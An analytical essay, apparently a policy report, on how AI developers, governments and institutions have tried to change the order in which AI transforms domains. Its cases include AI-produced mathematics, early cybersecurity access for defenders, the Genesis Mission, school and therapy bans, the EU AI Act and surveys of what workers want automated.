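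Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had already made major progress on the same equations in August. 华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, a Chinese news report, reports Buckmaster's account that OpenAI offered him first authorship and computing power if he left Alpöge off the paper. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the OpenAI project, says the offers were meant to help Buckmaster. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had also greatly improved on decades-old work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that dates from 1859.

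Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems and expect it could speed up real understanding, but they object to using those problems as a benchmark.

The medallists explain that famous problems have served as landmarks. Solving one used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and put into textbooks. An AI system can produce a solution without the insight or the work that followed from it. The medallists fear that a flood of "true/false" statements will ruin fertile areas of research, and that rushed announcements leave no time to isolate the new ideas or credit earlier work. Supervisors also choose problems to help students develop their skills,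 and students don't develop them when a machine supplies the answer.

The medallists end their declaration by arguing that whether AI benefits or damages mathematics will depend largely on "the decisions of the humans in control of this new technology". More than 7,000 people signed it within a week. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had raised related concerns in June, but the medallists' September declaration was much more hostile to the companies. Tao's views had changed too. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months earlier.

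The economist Cowen (2026), in *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, objected to that claim about choice, for which the declaration gives no argument. Cowen dislikes the thought of fewer economists carrying the discipline's insights in their heads, but still expects AI to bring the field enormous benefits that today's economists can't foresee. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that ideas of understanding have always changed. Computer-assisted proofs were once new, and some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen was writing as an individual, not on behalf of the company.

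Dan Roberts, a research leader at OpenAI, acknowledged that rapid progress would be disruptive and said the company wanted more contact with mathematicians. OpenAI also withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after mathematicians there protested. But on October 6, less than four weeks after the declaration, it published 722 more papers. Mathematicians who advise the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

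*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed this release. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and the resulting papers fall into 372 groups of related results. About 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof, which leaves more than 200 for people to check. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day because of a sign error. The prompts were available for only ten results, so other mathematicians would find it hard to learn how the model reached its results.

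In October OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians evaluate AI-produced research. The total includes $5 million from OpenAI and combines cash with computing resources, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The Association for Human Mathematics, a new group of concerned mathematicians, objected that "mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," according to Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026).

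The sums illustrate that human review is the bottleneck. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, running the model on all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than OpenAI has pledged for people to review the results.

The declaration did not change which domains came first, and it hardly could have, because at least two companies already had the ability. The medallists were asking for a different order within mathematics, in which ideas get written up and understood before the next batch of answers arrives. OpenAI could do this at little commercial cost by publishing more slowly and with better explanations. But a rival might then announce the big results first, which seems to be what the company was worried about.

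Cowen's doubt therefore seems right about the famous problems, because other people were about to solve them anyway. It is less convincing about how the answers reach mathematicians, because a developer controls its own prompts, write-ups and publication dates whatever its rivals do.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, generally available. The model was very good at finding security holes in software and at writing code to exploit them. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It let partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation use the model on their own systems, along with more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

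The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Fixing the flaws was harder than finding them, and developers had fixed less than 1% of them when Anthropic announced the project.

Two weeks after the announcement, Mozilla, a well-staffed organisation, released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22. Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers, who may need months to fix that many flaws, and users must then install the update.

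OpenAI chose to offer access more widely. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity use its models for security work the models might otherwise refuse, and set aside $10 million in credits. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI said it would extend the programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. It also offered them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer restrictions on defensive work.

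Anthropic's short list of partners is easier to supervise, but it favours large companies and makes Anthropic the judge of whose software matters. OpenAI's broader access reaches small hospitals and volunteer programmers, who probably need more help than Apple does, but an attacker is more likely to get past an identity check than to gain entry to a project with a few dozen members. Buterin's preference for defences that spread power favours OpenAI's design, provided the checks work.

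Glasswing had no fixed end date, so the head start it gave defenders would last until another developer offered a similar model. That happened about two weeks later, in April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying customers. The UK's AI Security Institute found its cyber skills comparable to those of Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 had safeguards against misuse, so its release didn't give every attacker the same capabilities.

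Of all the choices developers have made, this one most plausibly changed the order in a way that matters. Mozilla fixed 271 security flaws while few outsiders had a model that could find them. But this head start lasted only weeks, and it helped only where someone could write and distribute fixes that quickly. It might have protected more people if Anthropic had spent more of the $100 million on paying maintainers to fix flaws and less on credits for finding them. Open-source groups received only $4 million in cash.

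### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its clearest promise about computing power in July 2023, when it said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would use it to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. OpenAI's stated reason was that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and nobody knew how to steer it.

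The team published some research, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but the team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers into other teams. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

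Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have been smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of what it had later. If a company triples its stock of chips every year, a fifth of the original stock is about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. If the company also spreads its use of that fifth over four years, the share in any one year is even smaller.

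Outsiders also couldn't check the pledge, because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had secured, how much the team was to get each year, or what counted as alignment work. A team inside a company competes for chips with products that bring in money this quarter, and it can't easily appeal to a promise with no schedule. A pledge to spend a share of *current* computing power, with an outside auditor reporting the figure every quarter, would have been much harder to ignore.

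In this case the order stayed as it was, or got worse. In 2023 OpenAI planned to automate alignment research first. By 2025 it had instead attached a date and hundreds of thousands of chips to the goal of an automated researcher for AI in general. Such a system could also work on alignment, but OpenAI would have to assign it to that work under the same commercial pressures.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

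A charity that owns part of an AI company should, in principle, have more freedom. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation committed $25 billion to health, including cures for diseases, and to "AI resilience". AI resilience means protection against the risks that AI creates, much as the cybersecurity industry protects internet users. According to the strategic arguments, both domains should move early.

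The commitment had no timetable. By the end of 2025 the foundation had announced $40.5 million in grants to 208 community nonprofits, but this money came from a separate fund. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, on jobs and community programmes as well as health and resilience. It also hired Jacob Trefethen to lead its health work. Fist and colleagues used his list of neglected vaccines and medicines.

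The foundation may not spend the full $1 billion it has planned, and even at that yearly rate, its $25 billion commitment would last 25 years. The US National Institutes of Health spend nearly $50 billion a year, so the foundation is unlikely to change medicine as a whole. It could still make a large difference to research on a disease that few others fund, or to a step like clinical trials, where better models don't help much by themselves. A billion dollars would make much more difference in AI resilience, which had few big funders before.

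The foundation's wealth consists mostly of OpenAI shares, which gain value when the company sells more general-purpose AI. If the company slowed down to let protections catch up, the foundation might have less money to pay for them. Its spending also lags behind the value of its shares. Investors can value the company today for the AI they expect it to sell in five years, but the foundation has to sell or borrow against shares, hire staff and find good projects before a laboratory can buy anything. It is too early to say whether these grants have changed the order in which AI transforms different domains.

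### What one company can do alone

Developers had the most freedom when their choice also helped them sell something or required them to give up little. Anthropic gave up some revenue by restricting Mythos Preview, but the restrictions also introduced the model to many of the world's largest software companies. OpenAI's superalignment team couldn't argue that its work met either condition, and it didn't get the chips it needed, which OpenAI could otherwise have used for products.

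Commercial pressure doesn't fully explain what developers choose to work on. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, though nobody was going to pay it much for an answer. A company that can do this for prestige could put the same effort into pandemic defence. Executives' preference for spending on projects that make headlines is a bigger obstacle than any shortage of money caused by competition.

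Holding something back is harder to do alone, because the delay lasts only until the closest rival catches up, and a company that isn't in the lead causes no delay. Waiting a year to release Mythos Preview would have delayed public access to similar capabilities by only about two weeks, unless OpenAI had also waited.

Rivals watch each other closely, so one company's choices can affect what others do. OpenAI took on a famous problem after a rumour about Anthropic, and it expanded its programme for defenders a week after Anthropic announced one. The first effort used a lot of computing power on a result that was probably coming anyway, while the second gave thousands more defenders better tools. A developer that wants to advance a neglected domain might therefore do well to announce an early success there, so that competitors try to beat it. This should work best where results come quickly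 and are easy to compare, as in mathematics or security. It would be much harder with a vaccine, because a rival would have to wait years for a trial before it could claim a better result.

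## What governments and institutions have promoted, delayed or banned

Governments can do more than a single developer, because their laws bind every company in their territory and public money can pay for work that no company would fund. But a government that wants to speed up the use of AI in medicine, or delay it in schools, usually has to act on hospitals and schools. It has much less control over what people do with a general chatbot at home.

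National plans tend to come with a large sum of money and a target, but neither shows that anyone works differently yet. Bans start on a definite date, but they are also hard to assess because it is difficult to see what people do instead.

### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to use AI to double American scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, leads the programme. The executive order that launched it committed no funding, according to the American Institute of Physics.

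The funding came later, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes all of it as "Federal commitments". The table lists the funding sources reported in AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

| Source | Amount | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Over $250 million | For research awards already announced |
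| Department of Defense, 2026 budget | Over $200 million | "On track" to commit |
| Department of Defense, 2027 budget | Over $1.3 billion | Pledged for a budget year that had not begun |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Its head's estimate for the next few years |
| Companies and other partners | Over $800 million | May include contributions in kind, such as Google's $40 million in AI tokens and cloud credits |

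The federal amounts in the table add up to about $1.85 billion, most of it for a future year. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that the Department of Energy had also awarded $320 million to develop the mission's shared computing platform. That brings total awards to at least $570 million, compared with the headline figure of more than $5 billion. Awards are paid out over time, so this total isn't the amount spent so far. The largest, for AI and nuclear energy, provides $60 million over three years.

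Much of the money isn't new either. IFP found that most of the department's awards came out of its regular budget, and that Trump did not directly request money for Genesis in the 2027 budget. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, said in Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that it will last only if Congress increases research funding and writes the mission into law. Gil has rejected reports that the department is diverting research funds to Genesis. The dispute affects the order of transformations because, if AI projects displace laboratory experiments, scientists could end up with more hypotheses and fewer ways to test them, and testing is already the bottleneck.

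By October the mission had 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The 278 announced in July share roughly $300 million, so excluding the largest, they average less than $1 million each. That is small compared with Myers's estimate that it takes about $4 million to move a scientist some way from their earlier work. But many of these scientists can keep their topic and change only their tools, which should cost less.

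The mission's 18 official challenges follow no obvious order. They include childhood cancer, the power grid, space data, early detection of biological threats and faster design of nuclear weapon components. One would improve AI chips, which could speed up every other domain. If all 18 went equally well, AI would transform government-backed science earlier relative to other domains, but pandemic defence would not advance relative to weapons design.

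Some challenges address bottlenecks that better models can't remove. Several agencies plan to build autonomous laboratories, and the Department of Veterans Affairs would combine its health records and genetic data with the Department of Energy's supercomputers. These plans are the most likely to help AI transform a domain sooner. After one year, though, the only available measure is a count of projects, which is weak evidence of scientific productivity.

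### AI Plus and the problem of measuring adoption

China's plan has numerical targets for use. *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), from China's State Council, names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. It calls for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The livelihoods field includes more AI-assisted medical diagnosis and AI for companionship, as Sheehan notes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*

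The plan came without guidance on how to measure penetration, according to the United States Studies Centre, a research centre in Australia. This has turned out to be a serious gap, because the official figures from 2026 are very far apart:

- The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, says the overall penetration of AI in key industries has passed 80%, as reported in Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026).
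- The industry ministry says more than 30% of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the middle of the year, according to Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026).
- A state research centre found that 10.6% of larger manufacturers used large AI models to change how they work, as 马 and 汪 report in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (2026).

All three could be true. An industry might count as "penetrated" once some of its firms use AI somewhere, and a camera that spots scratched parts is AI but not a large model. But a government could announce that it had met the 70% target early or was far from it, depending on the definition it chose.

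The change over time is more informative than any of these levels. The research centre also found AI in 34.2% of key manufacturing uses, up 5.5 percentage points from the year before. That is steady growth and doesn't suggest a sudden jump after the plan. We can't say how much of the increase the plan caused without knowing how fast adoption grew before it. The Wire China (2026) reported early in the year that adoption in China was still significantly lower than in the United States.

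Chinese officials and advisers discuss which sectors should go first. The planning agency gives priority to mining, work at heights and disaster response. Zhu Keli, who heads a Chinese economic research institute, expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to lead because their problems are clear and the value of solving them is easy to measure. Zhu wants education, healthcare and public governance to proceed steadily, without rushing. Ministries have added plans for single sectors. The software plan aims to get AI coding tools and platforms into more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028, according to *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (闫, 2026).

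China's plan comes closer to setting a real order than anything in Genesis, but that order is also close to the one a market would choose. A mine owner who can measure the savings from an AI system has good reason to buy it without a government plan. The plan is more likely to make a difference in disaster response, where there are few paying customers. It is also more likely to do so through China's more than 30 pilot bases, which let companies test AI and turn the results into shared standards.

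### Apply AI

The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) is meant to increase the use of AI by European organisations in ten industries and the public sector. It encourages an "AI first policy", under which organisations consider AI whenever they tackle a problem. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that the strategy's €1 billion in funding comes from existing EU funds.

The ten industries include healthcare, manufacturing, defence, transport and energy. Fewer than 14% of EU businesses used AI when the strategy came out, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet*. Two months later Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the share at 20% for 2025. Eurostat collected most of that data before the strategy came out, so the Commission can't credit the strategy with the rise. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, also found that adoption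 grew between 2021 and 2025, with large gaps between countries, sectors and firm sizes.

The strategy includes an observatory that is supposed to develop performance indicators and monitor AI's effects, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). A year later, the European Commission's *Commission hosts Apply AI Summit to boost Europe’s AI innovation and uptake* announced a summit with nearly 1,000 guests and awards for three start-ups, but gave no adoption figures. There is so far no sign that the strategy has moved any of the ten industries relative to the others.

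In *Apply AI*, Virginia Dignum (2026), a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, argues that "AI first" policies put the burden of proof on those who doubt AI. She argues that an organisation should start by asking what it wants to achieve and whether AI is the right means. Under an AI-first policy, for example, a hospital with a staffing problem might buy a triage chatbot without considering whether another nurse would help more.

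### School bans

Some school districts, by contrast, have restricted AI. New York City has paused student use of AI through eighth grade for the 2026–27 school year, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). Los Angeles, the second-largest district, had announced a moratorium for all students, *Education Week* reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026).

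Under New York's rules for schools, AI reaches teachers before students, and older students before younger ones. Teachers may use AI to prepare lessons, but not to grade work, counsel students in crisis or decide who moves up a year. High school students get limited access for subjects such as AI literacy. Students with disabilities and those learning English keep their assistive technology.

The city has reversed its policy before. In January 2023 it blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks, then lifted the block four months later. In March 2026 it adopted a "traffic light" system that let students use AI with caution. Gould reports that parents criticised the system as vague and that thousands signed a petition for a moratorium. More than half of the City Council also asked for a halt to expanded AI use in classrooms, according to Taitt. Because the policy keeps changing, a company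 developing AI tutors for the city's schools can't plan very far ahead.

Research on learning gives neither side much support. A Stanford review found 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only 52 of them could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently (*Education Week*, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*, 2026).

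An experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey shows why the type of use matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) let some students practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot and others with a tutor chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the tutor scored about the same as students who had never had AI, but those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower.

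It therefore matters what students use after a ban. A school can remove a supervised tutor from its classrooms, but it can't stop a 13-year-old from pasting homework into a chatbot in the evening. If the ban mostly removes tutors and leaves chatbots that hand over answers, students could end up with the worse kind of AI. On the other hand, the ban protects hours when children have to think for themselves, and a seven-year-old is less likely than a teenager to find a substitute at home.

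New York could measure the effects of its pause because the rules change sharply between eighth and ninth grade. Researchers could compare how AI use and test scores develop on either side of that cutoff, then make the same comparison in a district with no ban to remove the effect of starting high school. They would also have to ask students about AI use at home. Without such a study, the city will have little more evidence than it had at the start when it decides next summer whether to extend the pause.

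### AI therapy in Illinois

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

The law changed what companies offered. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some apps had blocked users in states with such laws, and others were waiting for more legal clarity. People in Illinois who downloaded Ash, an AI therapy app, got a message urging them to write to their legislators.

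It is much less clear that people in Illinois stopped confiding in AI. The law covers services offered as therapy, so it largely doesn't cover a general chatbot that nobody markets as therapy, even if someone talks to it about depression every night. Developers can also market an app as a "wellness" or self-help tool instead. A person who loses access to a specialised app may therefore move to a general chatbot. That could be safer or more dangerous, depending on the two products, and the law doesn't require anyone to compare them.

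Some evidence suggests that a specialised product can help. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Depressive symptoms fell 51% on average among those who used it, a much larger improvement than in the comparison group. But that group was only on a waiting list, so part of the effect may come from getting any attention at all. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in, which most apps don't offer.

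Illinois law has no way for an AI system to earn approval as a therapist, so Therabot would still be illegal in that role even after a much better trial. Medicines face a stricter test than therapy apps ever did, but their makers can pass it. A ban without a test holds a domain back until legislators revisit the ban, however good the technology becomes.

### Europe's prohibited and high-risk uses

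The EU's AI Act is the broadest attempt to regulate AI by use. It prohibits a few uses, imposes duties on others it classes as high-risk, and leaves most of the rest alone. The table gives the dates after the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, which were in force by late July according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

| Uses | Status | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools | Prohibited | February 2025 |
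| Making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | Prohibited | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone systems for hiring, credit, education, law enforcement and border control | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, machinery and vehicles | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists exam scoring, CV sorting and robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses. These uses remain legal, but their providers will have to manage risks, document how their systems work and make sure people can oversee them.

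Together, the categories imply an order in which coding, marketing and most office work can go ahead, while hiring, schooling, policing and medicine take on extra costs. The Act also exempts scientific research and military uses, so it does not delay the use of AI in warfare, which many people would put last.

So far the order exists mostly in the text of the law, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for regulated products. The EU postponed them because the technical standards, assessment systems and guidelines that companies need were not ready, according to the law firm Cobalt. Some companies may have held back in anticipation of the duties, but nobody has measured this.

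The postponement may speed up adoption in the sectors the Act was meant to slow. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. A company with a hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it before December 2027 and then change it as little as possible.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were largely cosmetic and mainly postponed the requirements. That criticism has some force. If the duties are worth imposing, a delay of more than a year leaves people unprotected, and if they aren't, it would have been better to change them.

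### From model to patient: an eye exam

Medicine shows most clearly how the separate steps combine, because a new tool may need a regulator's permission, a source of payment and a licensed user. IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, was the first AI system that American regulators allowed to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the image. It examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness if untreated.

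| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Trial with 900 people in ordinary primary-care clinics | 2017 |
| Authorisation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | April 2018 |
| National billing code takes effect | January 2021 |
| Medicare sets a national payment rate | January 2022 |

The FDA authorised the system less than a year after the trial enrolled its last patients. The billing code followed nearly three years later, and the national payment rate another year after that. Clinics could legally use the system throughout this time, but they had to buy a camera and train staff without knowing what insurers would pay. Payment decisions, rather than FDA approval, therefore determined when an ordinary clinic could make a business case for the system.

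Licensing caused little delay because the system only decides whether a patient should see an eye specialist. The specialist still diagnoses and treats the patient, so no profession had to give up its central task. Licensing an AI system that prescribed treatment would have been much harder to negotiate.

Adoption was slow even after insurers began paying for these exams. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, Wu and colleagues (2023) searched about 11 billion insurance claims from January 2018 to June 2023 and found 15,097 for AI exams of this kind, in a country where about 38 million people have diabetes. The count misses exams that nobody billed under the new code, but including them is unlikely to change the conclusion.

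The harm from this delay is easier to estimate than in most domains. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly offered 164 young people with diabetes either an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or the usual referral to a specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam, compared with 22% of the others within six months. At those rates, offering AI exams to 1,000 similar patients would lead to 780 more completed exams. Only some of those exams would reveal damage, and fewer would save anyone's sight. Regulators and insurers are rarely held accountable for the exams patients miss.

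AI medical devices in Europe will have to satisfy the AI Act's high-risk duties as well as the existing law on devices, after lawmakers rejected a proposal to separate the two, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The new duties start in August 2028. Whether they delay a device depends on which step is slowest. Six more months of paperwork would delay a device that a hospital would buy at once by six months, but it wouldn't delay one that has to wait three years for an insurer anyway, if the paperwork is done during that wait.

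### Utah's prescription trial

Renewing a prescription is simpler for AI than an eye exam in most respects, because patients can pay for it themselves and the model needs no camera. The obstacle is that state law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. An office in Utah can suspend such rules for a company for a limited time and under agreed conditions, making it one of the few real regulatory sandboxes for AI.

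In January 2026 the state announced a trial with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The system checks the patient's history, asks about symptoms and side effects, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Each renewal costs the patient $4. The trial covers about 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers with a risk of abuse and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system may act alone.

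The accuracy figure behind the launch came from the company itself. Doctronic reported that its system agreed with doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That means four disagreements, and with so few cases the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 2%. Renewing a blood-pressure drug is also a different task from urgent care. It is easier in most cases, but the system must notice the rare patient who should stop taking the drug.

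The doctors' reviews provide better evidence, but they are too few to catch rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, there is about a 78% chance ($0.999^{250}$) that 250 reviews find none. Combining the results from many classes of medicine would help detect mistakes common to all of them, but not a mistake specific to one drug. A sandbox of this size can show that the system isn't obviously bad, but to show that it is as safe as a doctor, Utah would have to keep checking a sample of renewals after the first 250 and track what happens to patients, including whether fewer of them run out of their medicines.

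The trial changed when one use of AI became available in one state, but that doesn't mean it moved medicine ahead of other domains. Any larger effect will come from other states copying the trial or refusing to. For this, the results matter more than the number of renewals, so Utah would help most by publishing every review, including the failures.

An earlier agreement shows how a sandbox can inform legislation. Utah's office worked with ElizaChat, a company developing a mental-health app for teenagers, while it studied AI in mental health. In 2025 the state passed a law requiring mental-health chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI and limiting what companies may do with users' data. Illinois made the opposite choice that year and banned AI therapy.

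### Where rules by sector work

Regulating particular uses of AI has several advantages. Medical regulators already know how to read a trial, and school boards already decide what happens in their classrooms, so neither needs a general theory of AI. A mistake also stays within one sector. If New York's pause turns out to be a bad idea, children will have lost a year of AI tutoring, but the city's hospitals and software companies will be unaffected. Sector rules also suit services whose quality people can't judge for themselves, such as a chatbot that advises someone in a mental-health crisis.

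General-purpose models weaken these rules because one model serves many uses. American device law depends largely on what a maker intends its product to do. A company that sells software to diagnose eye disease has to go to the FDA, while a company whose chatbot answers a question about blurred vision may not. In January 2026 OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, and that its health features were not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In that sense AI reached patients long before most approved devices did, through a product that no medical regulator had assessed for that use.

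The cases differ mainly in whether the user needs something official. A patient needs a prescription that a pharmacy will accept, a clinic needs a code that an insurer will pay, and a pupil needs a grade that a school will recognise. Institutions control those things, so a rule can hold back the use of AI to produce them. Nobody needs a licence to receive comfort, an explanation or a finished essay, so a rule on institutions mostly changes where people get them.

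This limits what a government can postpone. It can keep AI out of the operating theatre and stop it from deciding who gets a loan or passes a year. But it is unlikely to delay AI in conversation, homework or medical advice unless it also regulates general-purpose models. The EU has begun to do that. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, as well as systems according to their risks. A duty on the model applies wherever people use it, including at home. For example, a legislature worried about therapy could require every large chatbot to respond safely to signs of suicide, whatever its maker says it is for.

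Rules on general models, however, are bad at setting the order in which AI transforms domains. A requirement that makes a model slower or more expensive to release delays its use in vaccine research as well as in advertising. A legislature that wants to hold back one use without pushing people towards a worse substitute probably needs both a modest duty on all general models and a test that specialised products can pass. Illinois has neither the duty nor the test, and the FDA has only the test.

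## Surveys of what workers and the public want AI to do first

Every attempt to change the order in which AI transforms domains reflects someone's view of what the order should be. Illinois legislators wanted to keep AI from treating people as a therapist, and OpenAI's executives wanted to know whether their model could solve a famous problem. Surveys give some idea of whether workers and the public would have chosen the same priorities.

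### What workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. The 844 tasks came from a US Department of Labor database, and all can be done on a computer. For each task, workers first said how much they enjoyed it and how much they would fear for their job if AI could do the task. They then rated how much they wanted AI to do it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

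Workers rated how much they wanted AI to automate their tasks, and the average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of tasks. It was 4 or more for 7.1% of tasks and 2 or less for 6.2%. Tax preparers were keen for AI to schedule their appointments, whereas editors didn't want it to write articles. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

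Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate how well current AI could do each task. They used the two sets of ratings to divide the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Do workers want AI to do it? | Can AI do it? | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 43.1% |
| Red light | No | Yes | 31.6% |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | Not yet | 12.7% |
| Low priority | No | Not yet | 12.6% |

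The two zones that workers want add up to 55.8%, so the cutoff for "yes" must be slightly less strict than an average above 3. Workers' wishes correlated only weakly with AI's abilities (rank correlation 0.17).

To see where investment goes, Shao and colleagues used a language model to match 1,723 AI companies backed by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, to the tasks they serve. In the results, 41.0% of the matches fell in the red-light and low-priority zones, which they call a critical mismatch. But those zones contain 44.2% of all the tasks, so companies choosing tasks at random would have landed in them slightly more often, and start-ups seem to be ignoring workers' wishes rather than going against them.

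Research papers on AI agents matched the R&D opportunity zone more often, but these matches are weak evidence of whom the research will help. The language model matched 1,169 of the 1,222 papers to a single task, in which computer scientists "create or apply new technology", and that describes nearly any paper about AI agents.

The zones themselves are also less certain than they look, because workers disagree a lot about the same task. After Shao and colleagues accounted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in ratings. An average task had at most about eight ratings. With eight, the share of the variation in task averages that reflects real differences between tasks is roughly

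$$\frac{8\times0.05}{1+7\times0.05}\approx 30\%.$$

The rest depends on which workers answered. Shao and colleagues repeated the analysis with 238 tasks that had clearer ratings and found similar shares in each zone, but similar shares don't show that any particular task is in the right zone. The reluctance across arts and media is more reliable than the ranking of individual tasks.

Many workers want to share tasks with AI rather than hand them over. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership, and for 47.5% of tasks they wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. They would apparently like to keep working jointly with AI for longer than they have to.

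Under the default order, AI may also reach enjoyable work early. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) surveyed 202 workers about 171 tasks. The workers associated the tasks most exposed to AI with creativity, positive feelings and autonomy.

### Where the public welcomes AI

In June 2026, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 9% were more excited than concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults concerned about AI* (2026). But their views differ sharply depending on how AI is used.

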